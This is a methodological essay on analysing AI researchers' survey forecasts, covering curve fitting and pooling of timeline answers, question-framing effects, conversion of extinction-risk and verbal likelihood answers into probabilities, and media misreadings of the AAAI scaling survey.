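The survey used two framings. In the fixed-probabilities framing, respondents said how many years it would take until HLMI was 10%, 50% and 90% likely. In the fixed-years framing, they gave the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. For FAOL, the longest period was 50 years instead of 40.

Either way, each person supplied three pairs of a year and a probability. These are points on a cumulative curve, which shows how likely it is that machines will have reached the milestone by each date. To fill in the rest of the curve, Grace and her colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a family of curves controlled by two numbers, a shape and a scale. If p is the respondent's probability at one of the three dates and q is the curve's, the computer looks for the shape and scale that minimize:

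squared error = sum of (p − q)²

In the fixed-probabilities framing, the median answers for HLMI were 5, 20 and 50 years. A gamma curve with a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 16.9 years gives probabilities of 10%, 50% and 88% at those dates, so it would closely fit someone who gave these answers.

Other answers fit badly. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that a curve with two adjustable numbers can match two points exactly but generally can't match three. Suppose a researcher thinks HLMI is 10% likely within 10 years and 50% likely within 20, but only 90% likely within 150, because she suspects that some obstacle could delay it for generations. The table compares two gamma curves that might represent her answers.

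| | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 150 years | Squared error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her answers | 10% | 50% | 90% | – | – |
| Curve A | 10% | 50% | almost 100% | 0.010 | 3.2 |
| Curve B | 22% | 39% | 98% | 0.032 | 1.5 |

Curve A has the smaller squared error, although it doesn't reflect her last answer. She gave a one in ten chance that HLMI takes more than 150 years, while curve A implies a chance of less than one in a billion. This mismatch adds little to the squared error because 90% and 100% are only ten percentage points apart.

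Adamczewski recommends log loss instead:

log loss = −sum of [p × ln(q) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − q)]

This measure penalizes a curve heavily for being nearly certain when the respondent is not, so curve B scores better. In the data, one respondent put the probability within 150 years at 90%, and the published method gave 99.98%, which turns odds of 9 to 1 into several thousand to one. Roughly the worst 15% of the fits he examined had errors this extreme. When a curve fit one answer badly, it was always the 10% or 90% answer, never the 50% one.

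Adamczewski also built flexible curves that pass through all three points, but neither these nor log loss changed the whole group's forecast much. Most of the original fits were acceptable, though he says he doesn't fully understand why the bad ones had so little effect. Lolić and Sorić likewise found that replacing the normal distribution brought only minor gains with inflation surveys. The fit still matters for knowing what a particular researcher believes, especially about very early or very late dates.

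### Combining the curves

Grace and her colleagues combined the individual curves by taking the mean probability at each date. Adamczewski took the median instead, and this changed the result much more.

Suppose three researchers put the probability of HLMI by 2050 at 5%, 10% and 90%. The mean is 35% and the median is 10%. For 2100 they say 20%, 95% and 99%, which gives a mean of 71% and a median of 95%. The median is lower than the mean for 2050 because it doesn't reflect how far the 90% answer is above the others, and higher for 2100 because it doesn't reflect how far the 20% answer is below them. Adamczewski found that the median starts below the mean and ends above it for HLMI, for FAOL and for each of the four occupations he checked.

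Averaging the dates at which people's forecasts reach a given probability is useless, because a few enormous answers dominate the mean. When the survey asked how long it would take until HLMI was 90% likely, the median answer was 50 years and the mean was about 457,000 years. A few enormous answers barely affect the median, which also produces the same curve whether one applies it to probabilities or to dates.

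Averaging such values can work well for ordinary economic forecasts. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* found that it always gives a narrower combined forecast than averaging probabilities, and performed better on growth and inflation forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. But suppose one researcher is sure HLMI will arrive around 2040 and another is sure of around 2080. Averaging their probabilities gives an even chance of each, while averaging their dates gives near certainty of around 2060, which neither believes.

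Researchers are split about FAOL. Adamczewski's curves for 2080 and 2100 show one large group with probabilities near zero and another with probabilities near 100%. The median is unstable in such cases. If 51% of researchers are in the doubtful group, the median is close to zero, but if two in a hundred move to the other group, it jumps to nearly 100%, while the mean rises by only about two points.

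Another option is the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to extreme probabilities. If two researchers answer 1% and 10%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric method gives 3.2%. If the first answer is changed to 0.1%, the ordinary mean falls only to 5.05%, but the geometric result falls to 1.0%. Adamczewski couldn't apply this method directly because so many of the curves reach 0% or 100%, and a single zero can pull the result to zero. He could have replaced the 0% and 100% values with less extreme ones, but the result would then depend on which values he chose.

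The table shows the dates by which the combined forecast reaches 20%, 50% and 80%. The first two rows are Adamczewski's reconstruction of the published method.

| Forecast | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, gamma curves and mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, gamma curves and mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL together, flexible curves and median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The reconstructed HLMI median matches the published one. For FAOL, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives a median of 2116, six years later than the reconstruction.

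The last row reaches 80% in 2103, before either of the other two. The switch from mean to median must be the main reason, because pooling the questions can't bring the average to 80% while both probabilities are below it. The mean for FAOL reaches 80% only in 2843 because a minority of researchers think it unlikely even after hundreds of years, and their answers have little effect on the median.

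Adamczewski has high confidence that his flexible curves are an improvement, but they hardly affect the forecast. His use of the median affects it a lot, but he chose the median mainly for convenience, and his confidence that it is an improvement is "very low".

He is moderately confident about pooling HLMI and FAOL because readers tend to remember one number, usually the earlier one. Of 20 articles citing the survey, seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six of these gave only HLMI, and none gave only FAOL. Still, the pooled date depends on his decision to weight the two questions equally, and nobody in the survey answered the pooled question. Printing both dates would be less convenient but would show readers how far apart they are.

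None of these combined dates shows how widely researchers disagree. In Adamczewski's pooled data, the middle half of researchers put the probability of full automation by 2048 at between 1% and 60%. The shaded band in the published charts is much narrower because it shows the sampling error of the mean. It shrank between 2022 and 2023 because more people took part, not because they agreed more.

### Same milestone, different dates

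The two framings produce different curves, although they should produce the same one. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the group given fixed probabilities expected a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years, while the group given fixed years expected it within 34. The survey assigned the framings at random, so the groups should hold much the same beliefs.

The raw answers also differed depending on whether the survey fixed the probabilities or the years, so curve fitting doesn't explain the gap. When asked how long it would take for HLMI to be 50% likely, the median researcher said 20 years. When asked how likely HLMI was within a fixed number of years, the median researcher said 30% for 20 years and reached 50% only at 40 years. The gap was clearer for retail salespeople. With fixed years, the median probability that machines could do the job by 2043 was 50%. With fixed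 probabilities, about 85% of respondents gave 2043 or an earlier date for a 50% chance.

One possible reason is that asking when HLMI will be 90% likely suggests it will become 90% likely at some point. Someone who doubts that machines will ever do everything can easily answer 0% for each of three fixed years, but has no obvious way to express that doubt as a date. The fixed years may also suggest a sensible range, since people often assume a pollster chose the figures for a reason.

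Experiments on other topics don't settle which framing to prefer. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, had 1,147 people forecast quantities such as the dollar's exchange rate against the ruble. The correlation between people's accuracy in the first survey and in the fifth was 0.58 with fixed probabilities and 0.26 with fixed values. Fixed probabilities therefore measure forecasting skill more reliably, although some respondents misunderstood the format and gave figures that fell when they should have risen. *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods*, an earlier experiment, found a slight but consistent advantage for fixed values, including in accuracy. ESPAI gives the two framings equal weight.

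The wording of the milestone matters even more. In every published wave, researchers have put FAOL more than sixty years after HLMI, even though an occupation consists of tasks. Once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they should be able to do every occupation, or be close to it.

| Wave | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
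| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

The questions differ in other ways. Only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the FAOL question, respondents estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation they expect to be among the last to be automated. Having just thought of such a job, they may choose a later date for all jobs. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* suggests that people may think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". It also suggests that they may estimate when employers will adopt the machines, despite the instructions.

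The survey also produced a third, less direct estimate by asking researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. If an area covered a quarter of the distance in five years, it would cover the rest in another fifteen at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, compared with direct forecasts of 24 years for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. This projection assumes a constant pace and concerns one area of AI at a time, so it doesn't show which of the two direct forecasts is right.

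Suppose a pollster asked the same researchers whether HLMI was "near", "some way off" or "distant", and an economist converted the answers into a median of 25 years. That estimate would be 8 years too late compared with the fixed-probabilities answers and 9 years too early compared with the fixed-years answers. If a second method gave 18 years, it would look better than the first under the fixed-probabilities framing but worse under the fixed-years framing.

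Changes over time are more reliable than levels, as long as the wording stays the same. The combined HLMI forecast fell from 37 years in 2022 to 24 in 2023. Even the 2023 framing that gave the later date, at 34 years, was below the 2022 figure. In the fixed-probabilities group, the falls for both HLMI and FAOL were far larger than chance would explain. A conversion of verbal answers about HLMI should therefore at least show that researchers expected it sooner in 2023 than in 2022.

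### Five percent or one in 15 million

Numerical answers about extinction can be far more sensitive to how the question is asked. In a 2023 report, Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute described a survey of 912 college graduates, whose median probability was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, people from the same sample first saw the chances of other events, such as 1 in 300,000 for being killed by lightning in one's lifetime, and then gave their answers in the form "1 in X". Their median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

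The first of these answers is 750,000 times smaller than 5%. Choices about curve fitting or averaging make far smaller differences. However, the follow-up changed both the format and the examples. Someone who has just read about lightning and about a random newborn's chance of becoming US president (1 in 10 million) may well choose a similarly small number. A fuller experiment would randomly assign people to four groups, one for each combination of format (percentages or odds) and examples (with or without the rare events).

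ESPAI asks for the probability, as a percentage, of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The medians were 5% or 10%, depending on the question. AI Impacts doubts that researchers who answer 5% mean a tiny probability. Someone who believed 0.0001% and felt they had to enter a whole number would presumably write 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave much higher figures, and researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave answers similar to or somewhat higher than those of other respondents. AI Impacts also knows of only one case in which the huge drop appeared.

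These are good arguments against the idea that researchers hold a tiny probability and round it up, but they are weaker against the possibility that many had no probability in mind. Someone who thinks "unlikely, but I can't rule it out" may write 5% on a scale from 0 to 100, or one in a million after reading about the odds of being struck by lightning, and feel equally comfortable with either answer. Researchers who have considered the question for years are less likely to do this than the public.

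ESPAI's answers also show signs of inconsistency. Researchers asked about extinction or similar disempowerment from any future AI advances gave a median of 5%. Those asked about the same outcome resulting specifically from humans' inability to control AI gave a median of 10%. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, but the same pattern appeared in 2022. Mentioning loss of control may make the outcome seem more plausible by bringing a particular story to mind.

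The question format affects the proposal to convert risk words with a matched subsample, in which some respondents choose a word and also state a probability. "Moderate" might convert to about 10% if the pollster asks for percentages, but to one in a million if the pollster asks for odds after a list of rare events. Half of the subsample should therefore get each format. If the results differ by a factor of thousands, the word has no usable numerical value, and the pollster should keep reporting the share of people who chose it.

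### Comparing ranges instead of stating probabilities

Surveys about quantities such as inflation can avoid both probabilities and preset ranges. *A choice-based approach to the measurement of inflation expectations* (Goldfayn-Frank, Kieren and Trautmann, 2025) proposes a "midpoint method" in which respondents only say which of two ranges is more likely.

For dates, a researcher could first give the earliest and latest years she considers possible for HLMI, say 2030 and 2094. The computer splits this period in half, and she says whether HLMI is more likely to arrive before or after 2062. She says before, so the next question uses 2046, halfway between 2030 and 2062. She says after, which leads to 2054, and then before, which leads to 2050. If the pollster stops once two successive midpoints are within five years of each other, 2050 becomes her median. The computer then splits the periods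 before and after 2050 in the same way to find the years by which she thinks HLMI has a 25% and a 75% chance of arriving.

Goldfayn-Frank and colleagues tested the midpoint method on inflation with 811 people in the UK and 4,018 in the US. They compared it with the New York Federal Reserve's format, in which people distribute 100% among ten preset ranges centered on zero. In the US, the average inflation rate implied by people's midpoint answers correlated at 0.75 with the single figure they had given earlier, compared with 0.20 for the preset ranges. Seeing the preset ranges also seemed to influence people's answers. Americans assigned a 17% probability to falling prices when the form offered ranges for them, but only 4% with the midpoint method.

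Answers can be consistent with earlier ones and still be wrong, so Goldfayn-Frank and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the true distribution was known. Participants drew 20 numbers from a set of 100, then described what they expected from another draw. The midpoint method came closer to the true average and spread than the preset ranges did. But it understated the chance of a negative number by 3 percentage points for one set and 10 for the other, because people were reluctant to name a negative number as their minimum. The preset ranges overstated that chance by 11 points for both sets.

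The first difficulty with dates for human-level AI is asking for the latest possible year. Many researchers think full automation of labor (FAOL) could take centuries, and some may think it will never happen, so they have no sensible maximum to give. The pollster could first ask whether the milestone is more likely to arrive before 2200 or to arrive later or never, and split the years before 2200 only if the researcher chooses the earlier period. For someone who chooses "later or never", the survey would report a median beyond 2200 rather than a specific date.

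Wide ranges cause problems even when people can name a maximum. If a researcher allows for a thousand years, the first midpoint is 500 years away, and she needs seven answers to find her median to within five years. In a 2026 policy brief, Goldfayn-Frank, Kieren and Trautmann warn that spreading probability evenly across a wide range is misleading, because most of the probability may belong near one end. They suggest splitting such ranges further. For AI dates, splitting by ratio might be better, so that a range from 5 to 500 years ahead divides at 50 years instead of about 250.

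They also note that a researcher who picks the wrong half at the first question will have trouble getting back to her real median, and her 25% and 75% dates will be wrong too. Near the median, the two ranges seem equally likely and she may answer at random, so the pollster should let her say she can't choose between them.

The method would be worth giving to a random third of the researchers in a future ESPAI wave, alongside the two existing framings. It avoids fixed probabilities and fixed years, which may be why the current groups' answers differ. Its median dates could be compared with theirs before anyone uses one of the three to judge a conversion. The method would not remove the gap between HLMI and FAOL, which comes from how the milestone is described. Nor could it replace a direct question about extinction risk, since a yes-or-no event has no range of values to split.

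## Likelihood words with printed ranges, and ratings of concern

ESPAI also asks some questions that respondents answer in words. One is about the "intelligence explosion" argument that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. In 2023, 299 researchers rated how likely this argument was to be broadly correct. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) shows that each answer came with a printed range of probabilities.

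| Answer | Printed range | Share | Cumulative share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quite unlikely | 0–20% | 23% | 23% |
| Unlikely | 21–40% | 24% | 47% |
| About even chance | 41–60% | 24% | 71% |
| Likely | 61–80% | 20% | 91% |
| Quite likely | 81–100% | 9% | 100% |

If respondents go by the printed ranges, the thresholds are at about 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, so an analyst can set the scale without a record of outcomes or the unbiasedness assumption.

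### Price ranges in Japan and Britain

Economists have worked with answers of this kind for years. Since April 2004, a monthly Japanese government survey has asked households how they expect prices to change over the next year. The survey now goes to 8,400 households, according to *Explanation of Consumer Confidence Survey* (2026) by ESRI, the government's economic research institute. Households choose among three ranges for rising prices, three for falling prices, and "no change". Because the ranges are printed, the only unknown boundaries are the two where "no change" begins and ends.

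Murasawa (2010), in *Measuring Inflation Expectations Using Interval-Coded Data*, showed how much more an analyst can learn from such data. Seven answer options give six independent shares each month. Estimating the mean and spread of a normal curve takes two shares and estimating the unknown edges takes two more, which leaves two to test whether the curve fits. The Carlson–Parkin method uses only two shares, so it can't test the curve, and λ has to come from another source.

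Murasawa compared the normal curve with a skew normal, which can lean to one side, and a skew t, which can also have thicker tails. The skew t fitted best throughout the period, partly because the other two curves are special cases of it and so can't fit better. The analyst still has to judge whether the better fit justifies the extra complexity.

Estimates can be imprecise even when the ranges are known. Murasawa (2017), in *Measuring the Distributions of Public Inflation Perceptions and Expectations in the UK*, studied a Bank of England survey with eight answers, the highest of which was "up by 5% or more". He fitted a curve that could have two peaks, in case the public had split into two camps. The estimated means were reasonably precise, but the estimates of the curve's shape often weren't, especially when most people chose the top answer, which could cover expectations of 5% or 25%.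 Data with 18 ranges, available since 2011, seemed to give precise estimates.

Probabilities avoid this problem because they can't go below 0% or above 100%. The intelligence-explosion question also lacks a "no change" answer with unknown limits. Its five answers give four independent shares, so an analyst can fit a curve with two adjustable values and use the other two shares to check it.

### From shares to an average probability

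The safest conversion assumes no distribution at all. If every researcher had in mind the lowest figure in the range they ticked, the mean would be:

0.23 × 0 + 0.24 × 21 + 0.24 × 41 + 0.20 × 61 + 0.09 × 81 = 34%

If every researcher had the highest figure in their chosen range in mind, the mean would be 54%, so the true mean must lie between that and the mean of the lowest figures. The median must lie between 41% and 60%, because 47% of researchers chose a lower range and 71% chose that range or a lower one. Because that range includes figures on both sides of 50%, the share of researchers who thought the argument more likely right than wrong is between 29% and 53%.

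A narrower estimate requires an assumption about where people fall within each range. The beta distribution is a natural choice, since it runs from 0 to 1 and can take many shapes. Its height at probability x is proportional to:

x^(a − 1) × (1 − x)^(b − 1)

A computer can search for the values of a and b that bring the curve closest to the four cumulative shares. With a = 1.23 and b = 1.60, the curve puts 22%, 48%, 71% and 90% of researchers below the four thresholds, compared with 23%, 47%, 71% and 91% in the survey. The mean is a / (a + b) = 1.23 / 2.83, or 43%, and the median is 42%.

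The table compares this with other assumptions. The logit-normal is a normal curve fitted to the log odds.

| Assumption | Mean | Median | Share of researchers below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta | 43% | 42% | 4% |
| Logit-normal | 43% | 41% | 3% |
| Normal | 42% | 42% | 10% |
| Even spread within each range | 44% | 43% | 6% |
| Everyone at the middle of their range | 44% | 50% | 0% |
| No assumption | 34–54% | 41–60% | 0–23% |

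The mean hardly depends on the assumed distribution. The median depends more on people's habits with round numbers. The smooth curves place it near 42%, but if most people who ticked "about even chance" meant exactly 50%, the median is 50%. The share below 5% is largely guesswork, because the survey doesn't distinguish a researcher at 1% from one at 19%. The normal curve estimates this share worst, since it gives 7% of researchers a probability below zero.

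A larger survey would barely narrow the bounds. The sampling error of the mean is only about 1.5 points with 299 respondents, while the bounds are 19 points apart. Offering ten ranges instead of five would roughly halve that gap.

The conversion does improve on the published summary in one respect. A converted mean uses every answer, so it measures change better than the median category. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives the median answer as "41–60%" in 2016, 2022 and 2023, which makes opinion look stable. But if about ten people in 2023 had ticked "unlikely" instead of "about even chance", the median would have dropped a whole category, while a converted mean would have fallen by less than one point.

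### The same word with a different range

ESPAI asked 912 researchers whether users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for the systems' choices. For this question, "unlikely" meant 10–40% and "very unlikely" meant less than 10%. Someone who thought the probability was 15% should therefore tick "unlikely" for this question but "quite unlikely" for the one about an intelligence explosion. A reader who compared only the words could mistake the same probability for two different opinions.

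*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports shares of 26%, 35%, 20%, 15% and 5% for the answers from "very unlikely" to "very likely". (The AI Impacts web page gives 5% for "very unlikely", evidently a slip, since its shares add up to only 80%.) The mean probability must be between 25% and 47%. The median is between 10% and 40%, too wide a range to show much about how doubtful the typical researcher was.

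### Small probabilities

Ranges are harder to convert when most answers lie near one end of the scale. ESPAI's numerical answers can be used to test this. Nearly every respondent divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of HLMI on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Among 2,704 researchers, the median for "extremely bad" was 5% and the mean was 9%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that 58% gave this outcome at least 5%, 38% gave it at least 10%, and about one in ten gave it at least 25%.

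Suppose the survey had offered four ranges divided at 5%, 10% and 25%. The shares would have been about 42%, 20%, 28% and 10%. An analyst who knew only these shares could convert them in three ways:

| Method | Estimated mean |
|---|---|
| Middle of each range | 14% |
| Beta distribution (a = 0.7, b = 6) | 10% |
| No assumption | 6–21% |

The beta estimate is close to the actual 9%, while the midpoint estimate is about 50% too high. The top range runs from 25% to 100%, so its midpoint is 62.5%, but most people in it probably gave much lower figures. The beta distribution still overestimates the median, giving 7% instead of 5%. Many researchers presumably wrote exactly 5% or 10%, which puts them at the bottom of a range.

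Researchers already use midpoints for this kind of question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience of a Harvard talk that Soares gave about his book on the danger of human extinction from AI. The survey adapted ESPAI's question on extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, added the assumption that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, and offered seven ranges as answers. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median of the midpoints rose from 50% to 70%, while the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%.

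The 20-point jump in the median is misleading because the median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which could be a change from 59% to 61%. The individual answers are better evidence of a shift: 29 people moved to a higher range, 6 moved to a lower one and 54 stayed in the same range. The respondents had chosen to attend the talk and had just heard its argument, so their answers can't be taken to represent the public's.

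The same ranges would distort a comparison with ESPAI. Its median of 5% falls at the bottom of the 5–20% range, so the midpoint method would convert it to 12.5%. For extinction risk, a pollster needs either several narrow ranges below 5% or a blank where respondents can write a number.

### Why concern doesn't convert

ESPAI also asked 1,345 researchers how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The choices were "no", "a little", "substantial" and "extreme" concern. For the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, 86% chose "substantial" or "extreme". The share was 79% for manipulation of public opinion, 73% for AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses, 73% for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, and 71% for AI worsening economic inequality.

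*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* acknowledges that the ratings can't show whether a scenario seemed likely, disastrous or both. Some researchers may also have considered how urgent the problem was.

Even if everyone calculated concern as probability times harm, readers couldn't work out either number from the rating alone. A 90% chance of 10 units of harm and a 1% chance of 900 units both give 9. False information was already spreading in 2023, so researchers who rated it "extreme" were mostly judging the harm. For engineered viruses, they had to judge both the harm and the probability. Comparing the 86% for false information with the 73% for engineered viruses therefore doesn't show which scenario researchers thought more likely.

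An ordered probit would still put average concern about false information roughly half a standard deviation above average concern about inequality, assuming that concern has the same spread for every scenario and that researchers use the same thresholds throughout. But no one knows what a standard deviation of concern amounts to in deaths, dollars or probability. The original 86% and 71% are easier to understand and require neither assumption.

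In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that concern and expected harm can differ. In late 2025 they asked 272 experts about 24 risks from AI. For risks within their expertise, the experts gave probabilities for five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. All the experts also chose the three risks that concerned them most. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth by concern but twentieth by average severity.

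Some of this gap may arise because experts could choose risks outside their field as top concerns but didn't rate the severity of those risks. Even within the severity ratings, two risks can have similar averages but very different chances of catastrophic harm. On a scale from 1 to 5, dangerous AI capabilities averaged 3.49 and false information 3.44. Yet the experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion, compared with 12.8% for false information.

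ESPAI's ratings are also three years old. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier development. In the 2023 ESPAI, 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The questions differ too much to measure any change, but the 2023 concern ratings may well understate how worried researchers are now.

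### Words and numbers from the same researchers

ESPAI doesn't provide a matched sample for the intelligence explosion, because each researcher received only one of three questions on the topic. The other two questions asked for percentages, but about different events. For instance, the median researcher gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance within thirty years. The converted median of about 42% lies between these figures, but almost any plausible result would too.

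In ESPAI, the researchers who rated their concern about the scenarios also gave numerical probabilities of extremely bad outcomes. Most of them also answered one of three questions about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.

| Outcome | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run effect, if HLMI exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| Extinction or similar, from future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
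| Extinction or similar, from inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Extinction or similar, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The published tables break down these answers by region, workplace and how much thought respondents had given the subject, but not by their concern ratings. AI Impacts has released the anonymized responses, so anyone could make that comparison. The most relevant scenario is one in which a powerful AI system with wrongly set goals causes a catastrophe. An analyst could group researchers by how much concern they thought this scenario deserved, then compare the probabilities each group gave for an extremely bad outcome. Concern about the scenario would be a usable guide to probability if the medians for the four ratings were, say, 1%, 3%, 10% and 25%, with little overlap between the groups, but not if people who chose "substantial" gave anything from 0%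 to 60%.

Each person's two numerical answers would provide a benchmark. If those two numbers are only loosely related, we shouldn't expect a number and a concern rating to be more closely related. The first row of the table has a much lower mean than the others, perhaps because dividing 100% among five outcomes discourages people from giving any one of them a large figure.

The concern ratings also cover only the next thirty years, whereas the question about extremely bad outcomes assumes that HLMI exists at some point and asks about the long run. Someone who expects HLMI in 2150 might give a high probability of disaster but report little concern about the next thirty years. Because AI Impacts assigned the questions independently, about 830 of those who rated the scenarios should also have forecast when HLMI would arrive. For them, the analyst could account for the chance of HLMI within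 thirty years.

According to AI Impacts, about half of the respondents, chosen at random, rated everyday AI risks before the survey first mentioned extinction. If their later probabilities differ from those of the other half, rating the risks first probably influenced their answers.

Even a close relationship between concern and probability would apply only to the scenario tested. Suppose researchers with "extreme" concern about wrongly set goals gave human extinction a median probability of 25%. That figure could not be applied to deepfakes, because a researcher can find deepfakes extremely concerning and still give human extinction no chance.

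## "Unlikely" and "very unlikely": the AAAI survey on scaling and general intelligence

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a US scientific society, reported that 76% of survey respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely meaning AI that matches or surpasses human cognition. This is the most quoted survey result on whether today's AI methods will lead to human-level intelligence, but it comes without published numerical ranges, which would show roughly what probabilities each answer covers.

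The 76% combines the "unlikely" and "very unlikely" answers. AAAI's summary of the results doesn't give the share for each, the full wording of the question or the other answer options.

### Who answered

The figure comes from a report by a panel of 24 researchers, which also drew on a survey of 475 others in the field (Smith, 2025, *Report on the future of AI research*). AAAI (2025) opened the survey to its whole community. About 20% of respondents were students, 67% worked mainly in academia and 53% were in North America. The report's introduction doesn't give the number of people invited, so readers can't work out a response rate. By comparison, for *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) emailed 99,516 randomly selected authors of AI papers in 2024 and had a response rate of 7.6%.

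The 76% probably doesn't refer to all 475 respondents, because they chose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning, and 31% chose embodied AI (robots and other systems with bodies). In the ethics chapter, percentages such as 58.75%, 49.38% and 71.88% are all consistent with 160 respondents. If the AGI questions attracted a similar share, between about 150 and 260 people answered them. With 150 respondents, the margin of sampling error on 76% is about ±7 points, compared with ±4 points for 475.

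Self-selection could matter more than sampling error. People tired of AGI hype, or people who work on AGI, may have been especially keen to answer. AAAI warns of this bias in its chapter on embodied AI.

### From "unlikely" to "dead end"

Some journalists stayed close to the survey's wording. Fortune (2025), for example, wrote that over three-quarters of respondents agreed that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. But the article used this to support Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had ruled out reaching human-level AI just by scaling up large language models. A respondent who gave scaling a 30% chance of producing AGI could tick "unlikely" and still disagree with LeCun.

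Other articles changed the claim more. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* replaced "current AI approaches" with large language models and applied the 76% to all 475 respondents. TechSpot said the question was about adding computing power and data to current models. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* attributed the doubts to "a panel of hundreds", but the panel had 24 members. Landymore, in *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions*, reported the two answers correctly, but under a headline that called the industry's spending a dead end.

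Calling scaling a "dead end" means treating both answers as a probability of about zero. Someone who gives scaling a 25% chance of producing AGI might call it unlikely to work and still consider it the most promising approach available. They might even think it worth billions of dollars, given how valuable AGI could be.

### What people mean by "unlikely"

A misunderstanding at the CIA strongly influenced the study of such words. In 1951 its Board of National Estimates told policymakers that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalls asking the other board members afterwards what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, although they had all agreed on the wording. Kent proposed a fixed vocabulary in which "unlikely" meant about a 25% chance and "almost certainly not" meant 7%, give or take 5 points.

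In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark tested whether people already used such words consistently. He asked 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers to match expressions with probabilities from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. For "unlikely", the most common answer in both groups was 20%, and about 80% of each group gave a figure between 10% and 30%. Only 68% of analysts placed "seems unlikely" in that range.

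Later evidence is similar. The University of Illinois' *Perception of Probability Words* gives 10–30% as the typical range for "unlikely" and 5–10% for "highly unlikely". *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares the official scales of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) and NATO, which differ somewhat. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) studies the scale US intelligence agencies now use, in which "very unlikely" means 5–20%.

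| Source | "Unlikely" | "Very unlikely" or the nearest phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Kent | about 25% | 2–12% ("almost certainly not") |
| Wark's analysts | usually 10–30%, most often 20% | usually 0–20%, most often 10% ("some slight chance") |
| University of Illinois | 10–30% | 5–10% ("highly unlikely") |
| IPCC | 0–33% | 0–10% |
| EFSA | 10–33% | 5–10% |
| NATO | 10–40% | below 10% ("highly unlikely") |
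| US intelligence today | 20% and up | 5–20% |

A researcher who gives scaling a 15% chance should therefore answer "unlikely" on EFSA's scale but "very unlikely" on the American one.

People don't reliably follow official scales anyway. David Budescu and colleagues tested how readers interpret the IPCC's probability terms. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, an EFSA document that reviews their work, reports that interpretations varied widely and often didn't match the IPCC's definitions. Readers took low-probability terms to mean higher figures than the IPCC intended and high-probability terms to mean lower ones. Giving them the conversion table helped only slightly.

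*Do Survey Response Scales Accurately Measure Customer Intentions?* (Brownback, 2026) reports two surveys of about 1,200 Americans each, in which respondents translated answer options into probabilities. Analysts often space five options evenly, at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Respondents generally gave higher figures than these for the "unlikely" options and lower figures for the "likely" ones. The surveys concerned people's own future behavior and disease risks, so AI researchers judging a technology may use the words differently. Still, an analyst who codes "unlikely" as 30% and "very unlikely" as 10% could easily overstate researchers' pessimism.

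### Words for rare and dangerous events

The same person may also use a word differently depending on the subject. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reviews evidence that people's interpretations depend on context, partly because they consider how common an event normally is (its base rate). For example, a 30% chance of rain may seem high in a place where it rains one day in ten, but low where it rains most days.

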